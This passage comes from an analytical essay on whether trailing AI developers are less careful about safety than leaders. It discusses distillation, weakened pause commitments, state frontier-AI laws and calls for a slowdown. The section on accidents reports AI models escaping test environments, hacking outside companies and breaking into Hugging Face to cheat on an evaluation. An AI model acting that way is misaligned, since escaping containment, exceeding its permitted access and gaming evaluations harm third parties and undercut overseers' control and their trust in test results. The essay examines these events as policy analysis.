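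Release dates don't help much either. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after first limiting it to selected partners at the American government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came out at around the same time. xAI and Meta may have hurried to keep up, or all three companies may have been ready. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how long each company had planned to test its model and whether it cut the testing short.

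### Catching up by copying

A follower that can copy the leader doesn't have to gamble. One way to copy is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers can also hire people from the leading companies or use published methods. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to an Epoch AI article.

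Copying is a low-variance strategy. A company that repeats what has already worked can expect to be a few months behind the leader, but it is unlikely to fall much further back or to take the lead. Unlike the trailing firm in Cabral's research race, an AI developer that is content to sell a cheaper model does not need to overtake the leader. It may still be unsafe, because it can copy a model's abilities without repeating the work that went into the safeguards.

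Chinese developers have usually disclosed little about safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Developers published a safety report with 3.6% of them.

That has begun to change, according to Thorbecke. Tencent became the first major Chinese AI company to publish outside tests for the most serious risks, in an 81-page report on its Hy4 model. DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing it in stages, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed.

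Moonshot's decision is the most informative of these, because it made its model less capable in one area while competing to catch up. The companies were still behind when they made the recent changes, which counts against the idea that companies can't be careful while they are behind. Another likely reason for the changes, according to Thorbecke, is that the Chinese government has announced plans for a law covering every stage of AI's life cycle. The institute's July grades don't reflect the changes, because it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

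### Promises the leaders have weakened

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, when OpenAI had the best model. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. The old version applied regardless of what other developers did. In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It accepts that this situation "has not yet arisen". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should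 do. Of its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The rewrite also added a requirement that Anthropic publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals, though Anthropic describes the goals as targets and not firm commitments. It promises to meet some of the industry-wide standards if it is confident that its competitors are meeting them too. In a log of later changes, Anthropic (2026) adds that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

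A policy that allows a developer to pause is much weaker than one that commits it to pausing. One commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

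OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when its updated *Preparedness Framework* said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. One Future of Life Institute reviewer saw the clause as a retreat because it makes OpenAI's safeguards depend on what its competitors do. The institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the panel's view that these changes have undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

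Anthropic made its strictest promise when it was behind and withdrew it when it was at or near the front. This is the opposite of what we would expect if developers took more risks when they were behind. It fits better with the finding that NASCAR drivers crashed more often when rivals were close behind them, and with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader becomes less careful as the second team gets closer.

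Another explanation is that a promise to pause at a certain level of capability doesn't constrain a company until its models approach that level, and the leader gets there first. Followers may weaken similar promises when their own models become as capable. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral had no published safety framework to weaken when the institute graded them.

### Accidents at the leading companies

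Several of the most serious incidents reported in 2026 happened at the leading developers. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, to cheat on an evaluation. They also breached a second company. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that both developers had been running these models without some of the safeguards they use on public versions.

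Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the leading companies have not always gone through much safety testing. He thought running them with safeguards off may have contributed to some of the incidents. If so, the leaders are less careful with their most powerful models than their public releases suggest.

However, counting incidents would be an unfair way to compare leaders with followers. A weaker model might have tried to escape and failed, and a company with poor monitoring might never have noticed. A company that reports its accidents will also look worse than one that hides them. If a leader reported eight of its ten incidents and a follower reported two of its twenty, the leader would look four times as dangerous in the public record, despite having had half as many incidents.

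By late September, OpenAI had paused training twice in three months because its models had escaped. Pausing gives rivals time to catch up, so the company was willing to lose some ground to deal with a danger it had seen. Uber made the same choice after its driverless car killed a pedestrian.

### Other reasons why followers score worse

Fuller disclosure by the leaders could explain much of the difference in grades. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on what companies publish, and admits that it often can't distinguish poor safety from poor transparency. The five companies that answered its survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) also have the five highest scores. Answering the survey counts as one of the 37 indicators and lets a company earn credit for unpublished work.

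Some indicators also reflect policies that careful companies might disagree about. One records whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists agree it is safe.

Company size may matter as well. A safety team of 50 would be 1% of a company with 5,000 employees but 25% of one with 200. Small companies may therefore do less safety work even if they don't want to take risks. Size explains less about Meta or Alibaba, which have the money to hire more people.

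Followers often release open-weight models to attract users, which makes some safety measures harder. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back, and users can train it further to remove its safeguards. The institute marks companies down if they don't prevent such training, so a developer could score badly because of how it distributes its models, even if it tested them as thoroughly as a leader would. But a company that knows about these problems and releases a dangerous model anyway has still made a choice about safety. If it did so because it couldn't compete with closed models, being behind would be an indirect cause of that choice.

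Governments also treat developers differently. In June 2026, American officials ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. The White House has since set up a voluntary scheme to review certain closed models for cybersecurity risks, but it reportedly does not cover open models yet, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Leaders may therefore look more careful partly because officials watch them more closely. Reviewers thought the grades of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba largely reflected national rules rather than the companies' own efforts. But strict rules don't guarantee a good score. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the world's most demanding AI laws.

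A company's leaders may matter more than whether it is behind. Reviewers wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the dangers of advanced AI, and a company whose leaders think this way would probably neglect those dangers even if it were ahead. However, leaders' public statements are an unreliable guide. The institute found that reassuring statements from the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how their companies behaved.

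Researchers could separate these explanations by following the same companies as they move ahead or fall behind, as the weightlifting study did with athletes. The index has only two editions, and its panel and indicators changed between them, so it does not provide enough data for this.

### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that developers should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He pointed to recent failures of safeguards and to AI's growing role in its own development. The essay followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused them of acting irresponsibly, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026).

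Fudenberg and Koh describe how Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. President Trump responded with his line about winning and promised not to slow AI down.

None of these companies had offered to pause first. When Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause earlier in the year, they said they would do it only if other well-funded developers, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could check. This condition would make sense if the companies feared a rival overtaking them more than they feared all of them continuing, or if they wanted credit for supporting a pause that they didn't expect to happen.

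A slowdown could protect the companies already in front, as critics such as Doctorow and Horowitz fear, but that depends on its form. Suppose a follower is four months behind. If a rule halved everyone's speed, the follower would need eight months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader would still be ahead. If the rule instead stopped anyone from going beyond the leader's present level, the follower would catch up in four months. A follower should therefore prefer the cap, while a leader that wanted to protect its position should prefer that everyone slow down.

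Musk's support is some evidence that the idea appeals to developers besides the leaders, since xAI is behind. But his support could be just as self-interested as theirs, because a limit on the frontier would give xAI time to catch up.

Outside safety checks could also favour large companies. If the checks cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. Anthropic recommends in its own policy that smaller developers be spared unnecessary burdens. Mills also raises the concern that some of the organisations that would do the checking have close ties to the industry or share its investors and funders.

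### What state laws require of followers

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and all three put their heaviest duties on large developers. GovAI notes that company frameworks such as Anthropic's became a foundation for California's and New York's laws, so a few companies' voluntary promises have become a legal minimum for some of their competitors.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers who train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

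New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to pay for annual independent audits, the law firm Morrison Foerster reports.

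These thresholds depend on a company's size, not on how far it is behind the frontier. Meta and Amazon earn far more than $500 million, so they are not exempt even if they trail. A smaller company could be only three months behind the frontier and still avoid the main duties. If it had caught up using little computing power, by distillation for example, its model might also fall below California's computing threshold, and then even the basic duties would not apply. Foreign developers of open-weight models are harder to regulate, because even if a state fines the company, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

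California lets large developers decide how strict their plans are, so a trailing company could obey the law with a plan that requires very little. But it would have to publish the plan, and breaking it would now be illegal. The audits in Illinois should eventually give researchers their first evidence about leaders and followers that does not depend on what each company chooses to reveal.
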